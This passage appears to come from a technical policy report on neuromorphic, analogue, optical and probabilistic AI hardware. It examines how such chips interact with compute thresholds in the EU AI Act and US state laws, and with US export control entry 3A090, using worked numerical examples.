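Models that use spikes more fully are smaller. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes a spiking model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained to imitate a conventional one. After training on 10 billion tokens, it could hold a simple conversation, and a version trained on 25 billion had better command of facts. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on only 0.5 billion tokens. The model averaged 31.9% on question-answering tests and 44.1% on common-sense reasoning.

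The larger *BiSpikCLM* training run would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out the compute for the model that *BiSpikCLM* imitated and any repeated time steps. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 32,000 times as many operations, and frontier models need still more. Scholze and colleagues, who build neuromorphic hardware, also write that demonstrations in their field lag behind mainstream AI.

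### Do compute rules fail for these chips?

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic systems undermine three tools of AI governance. Compute thresholds rely on more capable models needing more operations, but event-driven chips need few. Inspections rely on a model's weights staying the same afterwards, but some neuromorphic chips change their weights during use. Data rules depend on developers being able to list what a model learned from, but a device that keeps learning takes in whatever its sensors pick up.

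The EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both set compute thresholds. The Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

NorthPole is their main hardware example, but it doesn't support the claim about compute. They suggest it needs roughly a hundredth as many operations as an H100 for comparable accuracy, based on an approximate count of synaptic events. But the benchmark model is an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters, so it takes about 6 billion operations per token on either chip. At 28,356 tokens a second, the 16 NorthPole cards perform about 170 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of their 4-bit peak. These are whole-number operations, so a law that mentions only floating-point operations might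 not cover them, though lawmakers could fix that by rewording it.

The benchmark also measures inference, while the legal thresholds count training compute. NorthPole runs models that IBM has trained on other hardware. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would reach the EU threshold regardless of what hardware its owner later ran it on.

SpikingBrain's training compute is just as easy to count, because the training took place on GPUs. Converting the 7-billion-parameter model took about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of the roughly 7.6 × 10²³ already used to train the Qwen model it was based on, which saw 18 trillion tokens. A regulator who counted only the conversion would greatly underestimate the model's total training compute, as with any model adapted from an existing one. Counting would be harder for a large model trained on event-driven hardware, where the number of operations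 depends on how many neurons spike, but none of the language models described here was trained that way.

The objections about weights and data don't apply to these language models either. Anyone can download the 370-million-parameter model that Abreu and colleagues adapted for Loihi 2, and its weights don't change as it runs. Pan, Feng and colleagues name the datasets they used for the conversion.

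Kashif and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn that compute-based export controls may miss neuromorphic chips. Loihi 2, SpiNNaker 2 and NorthPole all fall below the limits of 3A090 because each chip performs relatively few operations per second. A buyer would therefore need a great many of them to run a large model.

Kashif and colleagues propose that chipmakers publish the energy a chip uses per inference on a standard task, as an alternative to counting FLOP. They build on NeuroBench, a set of benchmarks that university and industry laboratories proposed in 2023 to compare neuromorphic systems with conventional ones. It measures accuracy, response time, power and energy per sample. Before NeuroBench, each group tended to choose tasks and units that suited its own chip.

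Energy per inference is a good way to compare hardware but a poor guide to what an AI system can do. Kashif and colleagues report that Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs use 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much, to do the same task with similar accuracy. An inspector could still use energy per inference to estimate how much output a data centre's power supply would allow.

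### Chips that keep learning

The argument is stronger for chips that learn after deployment. Each Loihi 2 core has a learning engine that can change the weights while the chip is in use. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues used it to build what they believe is the first system on that chip that learns continuously from a stream of data (*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, 2025).

The system recognises household objects from video. Each "prototype" neuron stores one example of an object in its weights. When a new image arrives, the neuron whose example is most similar spikes first and silences the others, and its label becomes the system's answer. If no neuron spikes in time, another neuron signals that the object is new, and an unused prototype neuron stores it. A supervisor, which has the correct labels, signals whether each answer was right.

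In a test on 40 kinds of object, Loihi 2 took 0.33 milliseconds and used 0.05 millijoules for each step of answering and learning. A common method that retrains on stored examples took 7.3 times as long on a Jetson Orin Nano and used 341 times as much energy. After 25 videos of each object, Loihi 2's accuracy was 0.8 percentage points below that method's and 6.2 points below that of the most accurate method.

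This is good evidence that a chip can learn after deployment using little time and energy, but the system did only part of the job on the chip. A fixed network on a GPU had already turned the images into lists of features, and the time and energy figures exclude that work. The Loihi 2 version was also simpler than the full design. It never adjusted a prototype after writing it, and when it got an answer wrong, it stored the image as a new prototype.

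Hajizada and colleagues also counted operations and found that Loihi 2 performed more per step than the Jetson did with the same basic algorithm. Loihi 2 still used less energy because it ran at much lower power. This contradicts the idea that neuromorphic chips save energy by performing fewer operations.

For an inspector, the changing weights matter more than the number of operations. A home robot with a chip whose weights change during use might pass a safety test in January and recognise different objects by March. Two robots of the same model would differ because they had been in different homes. The maker couldn't list all the training data in advance, and the data might include images of people who never agreed to their use.

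Kashif and colleagues suggest monitoring this with a weight-change ratio, the number of weights that changed in a given period divided by the total. A sudden rise could reveal that a device was adapting or that someone had tampered with it. But a device can gain a new ability while the ratio stays low. If a device with 500 prototypes learns one more object after an inspector tests it, only about 0.2% of its weights change.

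A log of the changes would be more informative. Because the Loihi 2 system writes each prototype only once, its maker could record each addition with its date and rebuild the model as it was on any given day. A system that keeps adjusting its weights would need a much larger log. Loihi 2 is digital and its built-in processors can read the weights, but reading them after every update would slow it down. Analogue devices may not allow the weights to be copied as exactly.

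The law also depends less on fixed models than Kashif and colleagues suggest. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, depend on what a system is for, not on how much compute it used. The Act also provides for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, and lets providers have planned changes assessed in advance. Inspectors would still need technical means to check that a device had changed only as planned. Ansari's study compares hardware methods for monitoring AI but doesn't assess how they would work on neuromorphic chips.

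## Analogue, optical and probabilistic chips

Digital chips, including all those described so far, represent numbers as patterns of ones and zeros. Analogue chips represent them as quantities that vary smoothly, such as a voltage, a current or the brightness of a light. Fetching weights from memory uses most of a digital chip's energy, and analogue chips can multiply without doing it. Probabilistic chips use electrical noise to draw random samples. Most of the large savings reported for these designs are projections, and the working hardware is small. The designs matter for export controls because the main US rule covers chips with "digital processing units", and an analogue chip may not have any.

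### Multiplying with currents

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as a memory cell's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through the cell. The current through a cell equals the voltage across it times its conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. These multiplications and additions let the chip multiply a list of numbers by a matrix.

The matrix in the earlier TPU example had 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. To multiply the input (5, 6) by this matrix, an analogue chip sets the conductances of four cells to 1, 2, 3 and 4 microsiemens. It then applies 0.05 volts to the top row and 0.06 volts to the bottom row.

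| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row, 0.05 V | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 µA | 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 µA |
| Bottom row, 0.06 V | 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 µA | 0.06 × 4 = 0.24 µA |
| Current at the end of the column | 0.23 µA | 0.34 µA |

The two currents represent 23 and 34, the same results as the TPU's grid produced. All the multiplications and additions happen at once, and the weights stay in their cells. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store each weight in a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other.

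SRAM cells can do this too, but they are large and have almost stopped shrinking, so researchers prefer denser memories that keep their contents without power. Phase-change memory, for example, stores a weight by varying how much of a material is crystalline, which conducts well, and how much is glassy, which conducts poorly. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas et al., 2025) cites an estimate that chips with many layers of such memory could run mixture-of-experts models with up to a thousand times the energy efficiency of GPUs. Nobody has built such a chip for a large language model.

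The possible saving also depends on how many people are using the model. With one user and 8,192 tokens of context, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model make up 98% of the data that a chip reads for each token. With 300 users, the key-value caches total about 400 GB, and the weights make up only 15% of the data. An analogue chip that stores only the weights would therefore remove nearly all the memory traffic with one user, but only about a seventh of it with 300.

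Most designs leave the caches out of the analogue arrays because the cells are slow to write and wear out, and every token adds data to the cache. Büchel and colleagues assume that digital circuits handle attention at 16 bits and the analogue part only multiplies by fixed weights. If those multiplications used 80% of a digital system's energy and analogue arrays cut that part a hundredfold, the whole system would still use 20.8% as much energy as before, a gain of less than fivefold.

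### Noise, drift and converters

Unlike a digital chip, an analogue chip doesn't give the same answer every time. Setting a cell's conductance is imprecise, and the result also varies slightly between readings, with temperature, and with the voltage lost along the wires. If the cell meant for 3 microsiemens ends up at 3.1, the left column carries 0.236 µA instead of 0.23.

Phase-change cells also lose conductance over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. This is called drift. In a common approximation, conductance is proportional to t^(−ν), where t is the time since programming. With a ν of 0.05, it falls by 11% each time t grows tenfold. If every cell drifted equally, the results in the example would fall from 23 and 34 to 20.5 and 30.3, and multiplying both by 1.12 would correct them. But real cells drift at different rates, so a single correction can't remove the whole error.

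The chip also has to exchange data with digital circuits. Each row needs a digital-to-analogue converter to turn a number into a voltage, and each column needs an analogue-to-digital converter to turn the current back into a number. An 8-bit converter has 256 levels, so it could measure currents from 0 to 2.55 µA in steps of 0.01 µA. It would read 0.236 µA as 0.24 µA, but it would read 3 µA as 2.55 µA, the top of its range. A range ten times wider would fix this, but the steps would then be 0.1 µA and the converter would read 0.236 µA as 0.2 µA. In the hardware that Büchel and colleagues assume, the output converters have to use the same range for every layer of the model. They write that the power and area of analogue circuits rise exponentially with precision, so designers can't simply add more bits.

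Larger arrays need fewer conversions per multiplication. The 2 × 2 example needs four conversions for four multiplications, while an array of 512 × 512 cells needs 1,024 conversions for 262,144 multiplications, or one for every 256. At an illustrative 1 picojoule per conversion, the converters would add 1 picojoule to each multiplication in the small array and about 0.004 picojoules in the large one. But larger arrays also have longer wires, which lose more voltage, and this limits the size of an array. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 267,000 arrays of 512 × 512, even with only one cell per weight.

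### Why training is harder than inference

During inference the weights stay fixed, so the maker can program the cells slowly, then check and correct them. Training changes the weights repeatedly. It also runs calculations forwards and backwards through the arrays, and noise affects both directions.

Small updates are a particular problem because a cell has a limited number of stable levels. If the levels are 0.02 apart and training requires a change of 0.001, the cell can't make the change and the update is lost. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) collect small updates before programming the cells. In this example, 20 updates of 0.001 would add up to one step of 0.02.

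Even with this method, Li, Wu and Chen keep the model's original weights fixed on the analogue arrays and train only low-rank adapters, the small additions that Taalas's chip also accepts. In simulations with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, reshaping the inputs to reduce errors improved the results of this training. Training adapters is still much easier than training a model from scratch, which requires changing every weight many times.

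### IBM's language models for noisy hardware

IBM researchers have made the most direct attempt to prepare language models for analogue chips. Büchel and colleagues adapted two existing models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They didn't have the original training data, so they let each model generate its own text. They then trained a copy to match the original's predictions on that text while random errors disturbed the copy's weights:

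noisy weight = weight + γ × (largest weight in the same channel) × random number

A channel is the group of weights that produces one output. The random number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and γ was 0.02 to 0.03. If the largest weight in a channel is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, the typical error is 0.01. An error of that size hardly affects a weight of 0.5 but can cancel a weight of 0.01, so the copy has to learn not to depend on the exact values of small weights.

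Training a model to tolerate ordinary rounding didn't protect it in the same way. Rounding always changes a given weight by the same amount, so the model learns to compensate for those particular errors, whereas analogue errors differ from chip to chip.

The training used up to 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used for the original models. With realistic noise, the adapted models were about as accurate as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. When given more computation per question, the analogue versions gained at least as much as the digital ones, and did up to 4.74% better on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

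The researchers added the noise in software, basing it on measurements of real devices. Earlier tests on analogue chips had covered only networks with fewer than 50 million parameters, and Phi-3-mini is more than 60 times that size. The result also covers only accuracy, not speed or energy use. Digital chips can already run 4-bit models, so researchers would still have to show that analogue hardware can run them faster or with less energy.

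Adapters can fit a model to analogue hardware with less computation, because the original weights don't have to change. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (Li, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to transformers.

### A precise answer from imprecise cells

Zuo and colleagues at Peking University have shown that analogue hardware can also give very precise answers, at least for some problems. Their chip solves matrix equations. Given a matrix A and a result b, it finds the x for which Ax = b. They describe it in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (2025).

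The method repeatedly corrects a rough answer. For example, to solve 3x = 10, an inaccurate analogue circuit might multiply 10 by 0.32 instead of dividing it by 3.

| Round | Remaining error in 3x = 10 | Correction (error × 0.32) | New x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 10 − 9.6 = 0.4 | 0.128 | 3.328 |
| 3 | 10 − 9.984 = 0.016 | 0.00512 | 3.33312 |

The circuit is off by 4% each time, but each round corrects the error left by the one before, so the answer becomes 25 times more accurate per round. This works only if the chip can calculate the remaining error precisely, which Zuo and colleagues achieved by splitting each number across several 3-bit cells and combining the results.

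The researchers solved equations with 16 × 16 matrices on real chips to 24-bit precision, comparable to ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. In a simulated wireless receiver, three rounds were enough to match a 32-bit digital processor. They projected 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors, but did not measure the full gain on a chip.

The experiment has little relevance to language models, which multiply by matrices but don't need to solve equations with them. They also work well at 8 or even 4 bits, so they don't need this much precision. The method would be more useful in communications and scientific computing.

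### Attention with gain cells

In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (2025), Leroux and colleagues, mostly at the Jülich research centre in Germany, propose storing the key-value cache in gain cells. Most analogue designs leave this cache to digital memory. A gain cell holds a value as electric charge, and a transistor turns that charge into a current. Gain cells are quick to write and don't wear out the way phase-change memory does, so they can store new keys and values for every token.

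But the charge leaks away, so the design suits sliding-window attention, where the model uses only a fixed length of recent text. The circuits also can't calculate the usual softmax function, so the design uses a simpler one. An existing model doesn't work well after these changes, so the researchers developed a way to adapt one without training it from scratch. The adapted model processed text about as well as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

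Leroux and colleagues calculate that the design would compute attention up to 100 times faster than a GPU, using as little as one ten-thousandth of the energy. These figures come from circuit simulations and cover only attention. If attention used 30% of a system's energy, the design could save at most that 30%. A system that combined gain cells for the cache with phase-change memory for the weights could save much more, but it would still need digital circuits and converters between its analogue and digital parts.

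### Microsoft's optical computer

Light can multiply and add much as currents do. If two lamps have brightnesses of 5 and 6, and filters let through 10% of the first and 30% of the second, a detector that collects both beams receives 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 units of light. Filters of 20% and 40% in front of a second detector give 3.4. These are the results of the earlier example divided by ten.

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin et al., 2025) describes a machine that Microsoft researchers built on this principle. Tiny LEDs supply the light, a panel of adjustable pixels acts as the filters, and analogue electronics process what the detectors receive. The result goes back to the LEDs as the next input, and the loop repeats until the values stop changing, with no conversion to digital form between passes. For example, a loop with only one number might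 replace x with 0.5x + 3 on each pass. Starting from 0, x becomes 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, settling at 6. Each pass halves the gap between x and 6, so a small random error in one pass shrinks in the next.

The machine has 16 LEDs and holds 256 weights at a time, but it can run models with up to 4,096 weights by processing them in parts. It classified small images of handwritten digits and clothing. A digital computer prepared the inputs and read out the final answers, and the optical hardware did only the steps in between. The 70-billion-parameter model has about 17 million times as many weights as the largest network the machine can run.

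The researchers estimate that a mature version could perform 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. The H100's peak rate is about 2.8 trillion per watt, so the gain would be nearly 180-fold. But that figure compares a projection for a machine nobody has built with a chip already on sale. The design also suits models that repeat the same calculation many times with the same weights, which most language models don't do.

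### Extropic's random circuits

A generative model has to make random choices, and a GPU makes them by calculating probabilities and then drawing artificial random numbers. The American start-up Extropic wants transistors to make the choices directly by using their natural electrical noise. Each cell on its chip outputs 0 or 1, and its input x sets the odds:

probability of a 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

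An input of 0 gives a 50% chance of a 1, and an input of 2 gives 88%. Suppose each cell represents a pixel, and a cell that outputs 1 adds 2 to its neighbours' inputs. Neighbouring pixels will then usually be on together. A designer can adjust the connections between cells to make some patterns much more likely than others. The model starts with random dots and removes noise in several stages until an image appears.

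In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), Jelinčič and colleagues at Extropic estimate that probabilistic chips could match GPUs on a test of generating small black-and-white pictures of clothing, using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. They built and measured the circuit that produces random bits, but simulated the full generative model. The pictures are much simpler than the detailed images and text that commercial models produce, and the estimate excludes the energy used to train the model.

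### The 2022 test for analogue units

The first version of 3A090, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set a separate test for "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units. Exporters had to multiply the units' speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 8 and compare the result with 4,800. Analogue signals have no bit length, so the rule in effect treated them all as 8-bit numbers.

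The limit was therefore 4,800 ÷ 8 = 600 trillion operations per second. Some commentary on the rule gives 38,400 trillion, which is the result of multiplying 4,800 by 8 and is 64 times too high.

If a chip had both digital and analogue units, the exporter added their scores. A chip with 300 trillion 8-bit digital operations per second and 300 trillion 8-bit analogue ones scored 2,400 for each, and the total of 4,800 was exactly the limit. The rule's examples of computing units included memristors (a type of resistive memory), photonics, analogue memory and spiking units, so the bureau clearly had unconventional hardware in mind.

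The rule also counted operations differently from a typical data sheet. It counted 2N − 1 operations for a unit that produced an output from N inputs, and each adjustable weight counted as an input. A column of 512 cells has 512 voltages and 512 weights, so N is 1,024 and the count is 2,047 operations. A data sheet would normally list 1,024, one multiplication and one addition per cell. If an exporter treated each column as a unit, a chip could therefore reach the limit with a data-sheet rate of only about 300 trillion.

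In practice, the test would probably have missed many analogue chips because it also required a chip to exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. A chip that keeps its weights in place may need much less bandwidth than that, and the same condition had excluded Cerebras's WSE-2.

### What counts as a digital processing unit

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the analogue test along with the transfer-rate condition. It said it had changed 3A090 partly to simplify the calculations. Since then, the entry has covered integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that reach the limits for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

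Later amendments appear to have kept that wording, which the February 2025 text repeats. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only dates in a note about foundries. The summary of the bureau's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes changes for data centres, several countries and foundries but none to the definition of a covered chip. The notes to 3A090 don't define a digital processing unit or explain how to score an analogue processing unit.

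On a narrow, literal reading of "digital", an array that multiplies with voltages isn't a digital processing unit, so its operations don't count. The rule's history supports this reading, because the 2022 text treated digital and analogue units separately and the bureau then deleted the analogue part. The formula also requires a bit length for the numbers being multiplied, and a voltage or conductance doesn't have one.

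A broad reading relies on other parts of the text. The notes list in-memory processors among the chips that 3A090 covers, and the formula adds up performance "over all processing units" without repeating the word "digital". An analogue array with converters also takes in and returns digital numbers, so an official could treat the whole assembly as a digital unit. But the mention of in-memory processors is weak evidence, since some, such as IBM's NorthPole, are fully digital.

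The table compares the readings for two imaginary chips. The first has only analogue arrays and converters, and performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit inputs. The second adds digital attention circuits, which perform 100 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Both have a modern die of 800 square millimetres.

| | TPP, narrow reading | TPP, broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Purely analogue chip | None | 8,000 |
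| Mixed chip | 1,600 | 9,600 |

Under the narrow reading, neither chip falls under 3A090. The mixed chip just reaches a TPP of 1,600, but its performance density is only 2.0. Under the broad reading, both would need a full licence for China.

The narrow reading fits a purely analogue chip better, because the rule applies only to chips with at least one digital processing unit and such a chip arguably has none. A mixed chip is harder to judge because it clearly has digital units, and the instruction to add up all processing units could also cover its analogue arrays. A useful analogue chip for language models would almost certainly be mixed, since it would need digital circuits for attention or other steps. A careful exporter would ask the bureau for an advisory opinion before shipping one.

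Probabilistic chips raise a further problem because their makers care about how many samples the chips produce, not how many multiplications they perform. Suppose a chip has a million cells that each combine the outputs of 12 neighbours 10 million times a second, using 8-bit weights. If officials count each connection as a multiplication and an addition, the chip performs 240 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 1,920, but if they don't, it has no TPP score.

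Other entries on the control list cover some of these devices. Entry 3A991.p applies to fast chips whether or not they are digital, but its controls are much lighter. Entry 4A004 controls "optical computers" and "neural computers" for national-security reasons and sets no minimum speed. It defines an optical computer as having logic elements based on "directly coupled optical devices". Microsoft's machine turns light into electrical signals on every pass, so it may not qualify. A neural computer must be able to adjust its connections in response to earlier data, so the definition could fit a learning chip such as Loihi 2 better than an analogue chip with fixed weights.

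Entry 4A090 also covers analogue computers, but only if they contain a chip that meets the 3A090.a limits, so it doesn't settle whether an analogue chip meets those limits.

The gap has little practical effect while analogue chips remain small. The bureau could close it by deleting the word "digital" and again treating analogue operations as 8-bit. A chip with 600 trillion analogue operations per second would then have a TPP of 4,800, the same as a digital chip performing 8-bit operations at that rate.

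### Chips on older processes

Analogue chips depend less on the smallest transistors than digital chips do, because their memory cells do most of the computation. Designers can therefore use older processes with planar transistors. The export rule's formula for performance density doesn't count the area of these transistors.

Suppose the broad reading applies and an analogue chip has a TPP of 4,700 on a 400-square-millimetre die. If its transistors are non-planar, its density is 11.75 and it needs a full licence. A planar version has no applicable area, so its density is undefined. Presumably only the TPP limit of 4,800 then applies, and the chip needs no licence under 3A090. An official could argue that zero area means infinite density, which would cover every planar data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, but nothing in the text supports that.

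The exclusion can have the opposite effect on a package that combines old and new dies. Suppose a large planar die does the analogue work, with a TPP of 4,000, and a modern die of 50 square millimetres adds a TPP of 500. If officials score the package as one integrated circuit, its TPP is 4,500, but only the modern die's area counts. The density is then 90, and the package needs a full licence. Under the narrow reading, only the modern die's TPP of 500 counts, and 3A090 does not cover the package. Whether "digital" excludes the analogue die therefore matters even more for such a package than for a single chip.

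It is also unclear whether a die that both stores weights and multiplies by them is a logic die. If officials classified it as a memory die, its area wouldn't count, even if it used modern transistors.

The rules for foundries also leave out older processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced these rules in January 2025 because designers might misstate a chip's performance, whereas a foundry knows which process it is using. A foundry that makes an analogue chip on a 28 or 40 nanometre planar process doesn't have to presume that the chip belongs in the top tier.

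Focusing export controls on advanced manufacturing processes makes sense for digital chips, since an older process limits how much arithmetic fits on a die. It would make less sense if analogue chips made on older processes became good at running large models. China already makes chips at 28 and 40 nanometres in volume, so controls on the most advanced manufacturing equipment wouldn't stop it from making analogue chips on those processes.

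## Training-compute thresholds and treaties that count chips

Export controls rate a chip by what it can do in a second, while training-compute thresholds count the total operations a developer used to make a model, regardless of which chips it used. Faster digital chips shorten training but don't change the total. The thresholds are harder to apply to chips that skip operations, analogue chips whose operations no law defines, and inference chips used to generate training data. Some proposed treaties would limit or monitor the chips themselves, which would again require comparing different kinds of chip.

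### Limits in Europe and the United States

| Rule | Limit | Unit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Floating-point operations | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations | Revoked in January 2025 |

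The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

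California's SB 53 counts towards its threshold the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition almost word for word. The governor signed this amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

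The 2023 executive order also set a threshold for hardware. According to Ansari, it required computing clusters to be reported if they exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough networking. The order didn't specify a numerical precision, so the threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or half as many at 8 bits.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three proposals for regulating frontier AI before it in early December. At least one of them began with a compute threshold. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, uses California's limit and unit. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the limit, but not lower it, after considering progress in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware brings more developers over a fixed limit, which may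 be a reason to raise it. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, but the official could not lower the limit in response.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines that offer developers two methods. The hardware-based method uses records of the training run:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × average utilisation

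The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For most large transformers without sparse parts, this comes to about six operations per parameter per token, the rule of thumb used in the earlier examples.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 20% over the EU limit but only 12% of the American one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would take 35 days. A pod of 9,600 of Google's TPU 8t chips would take just under three days at the same utilisation, if the developer could train the model entirely at 4 bits. Both runs count the same towards the EU limit, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The export score, by contrast, gives a 16-bit operation four times the weight of a 4-bit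 one.

The hardware-based method is easy to get wrong on chips with several peak rates. If the developer trains at 8 bits and reaches 40% of the H100's 8-bit peak, the run takes about 17.5 days. Entering the 16-bit peak by mistake gives 6 × 10²⁴, well under the EU limit. Entering the peak for structured sparsity, which many data sheets list first, gives 2.4 × 10²⁵.

The Commission accepts any estimation method that is accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the figure reported. Even a careful provider could therefore estimate 9.3 × 10²⁴ for this model, which is within the margin and below the limit. The margin hardly matters for a model ten times over the limit, but it makes it less clear which models near the limit exceed it.

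### Operations that a chip skips

Suppose a developer trains a sparse version of the same model on a chip that executes only 31% of the operations. The total falls from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the EU's presumption no longer applies to the model.

The Commission probably wants the lower figure. Its architecture-based method estimates the operations performed, and it offers the six-operations rule only as an approximation for some dense models. Mixture-of-experts models already benefit from counting only the operations performed. If the 100-billion-parameter model used only 10 billion parameters for each token, training it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the count would exclude the unused experts.

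When the zeros are scattered, however, the total depends on the chip. A GPU mostly multiplies by a zero as it would by any other number, so on GPUs the developer would perform nearly all 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Two companies could train identical models, and only the one using GPUs would have to notify the Commission. This is a poor result for a rule that uses compute as a proxy for capability. A regulator could avoid it by counting the operations a dense calculation would have needed. But the same method would raise the totals of mixture-of-experts models, which use less computation than dense models of the same overall size and may be less capable.

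The saving may also be smaller than it looks. Running the model forwards accounts for only a third of the operations in training. If the chip skips 69% of those but none of the ones that calculate and apply the errors, the total is 1.24 × 10²⁴ plus 8 × 10²⁴, or about 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer would then fall below the limit only because the example started so close to it. In any case, none of the language models described earlier was trained on event-driven hardware.

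### What counts as an operation in an analogue array

A digital chip would need about 524,000 operations to match one pass through the 512 × 512 analogue array described earlier. The array performs no operations in the usual sense, because the currents do the multiplying and adding.

The operation count for training the 100-billion-parameter model on such chips depends heavily on the definition. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two run the model forwards, two carry the errors backwards and two work out how each weight should change. If the arrays did the first four and digital circuits did the rest, the digital operations would total 4 × 10²⁴. Including the digital operations that the arrays replaced would bring the total back to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

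Read literally, the thresholds count only the digital part of the computation. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers, and a voltage is not a floating-point number. The American laws also count integer operations, but a voltage is not an integer either. Digital training that uses integers therefore counts under the American laws but not, on a literal reading, under the AI Act.

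Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, providers should as a general rule include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. New York's Senate bill originally referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples, so it could have covered an analogue multiplication. The amended law limits the count to those two kinds.

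Legislators could measure training on analogue chips by the number of digital operations that would produce the same result, roughly as the 2022 export rule did for those chips. This isn't urgent, because analogue hardware can't yet train a model anywhere near the compute thresholds.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Inference produces synthetic training data and the attempts that models learn from in reinforcement learning, so a chip that nobody would buy for training can still add to a model's total training compute.

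The European Commission counts the operations used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer throws away. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The same reasoning would include failed attempts in reinforcement learning.

This can determine whether a model crosses the limit. Suppose the developer of a 100-billion-parameter model first trains it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 4 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on the best quarter of them.

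| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| First training run, 15 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing 4 trillion tokens | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Learning from 1 trillion of them | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 10.4 × 10²⁴ |

Without the writing, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the model would stay below 10²⁵.

Inference chips also make hardware records harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, writing attempts takes two operations per weight for each token and learning from them takes six, so writing accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer uses every attempt. Yet writing took nearly 70% of the time in the *EfficientRollout* measurements. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours, and assumed 40% utilisation throughout when only the learning reached that level, would estimate the total operations at two and a half times their real value. If the attempts come from a separate cluster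 of inference chips, a developer who checks only the training cluster's records will miss those operations and underestimate the total.

The architecture-based method is much simpler for a chip like Taalas's HC1. It calculates operations from the model's size and the number of tokens, so nobody has to decide how many multiplications take place in hard-wired circuits. If an 8-billion-parameter model generates 15 trillion tokens, this adds about 2.4 × 10²³ operations to the total for the model trained on them.

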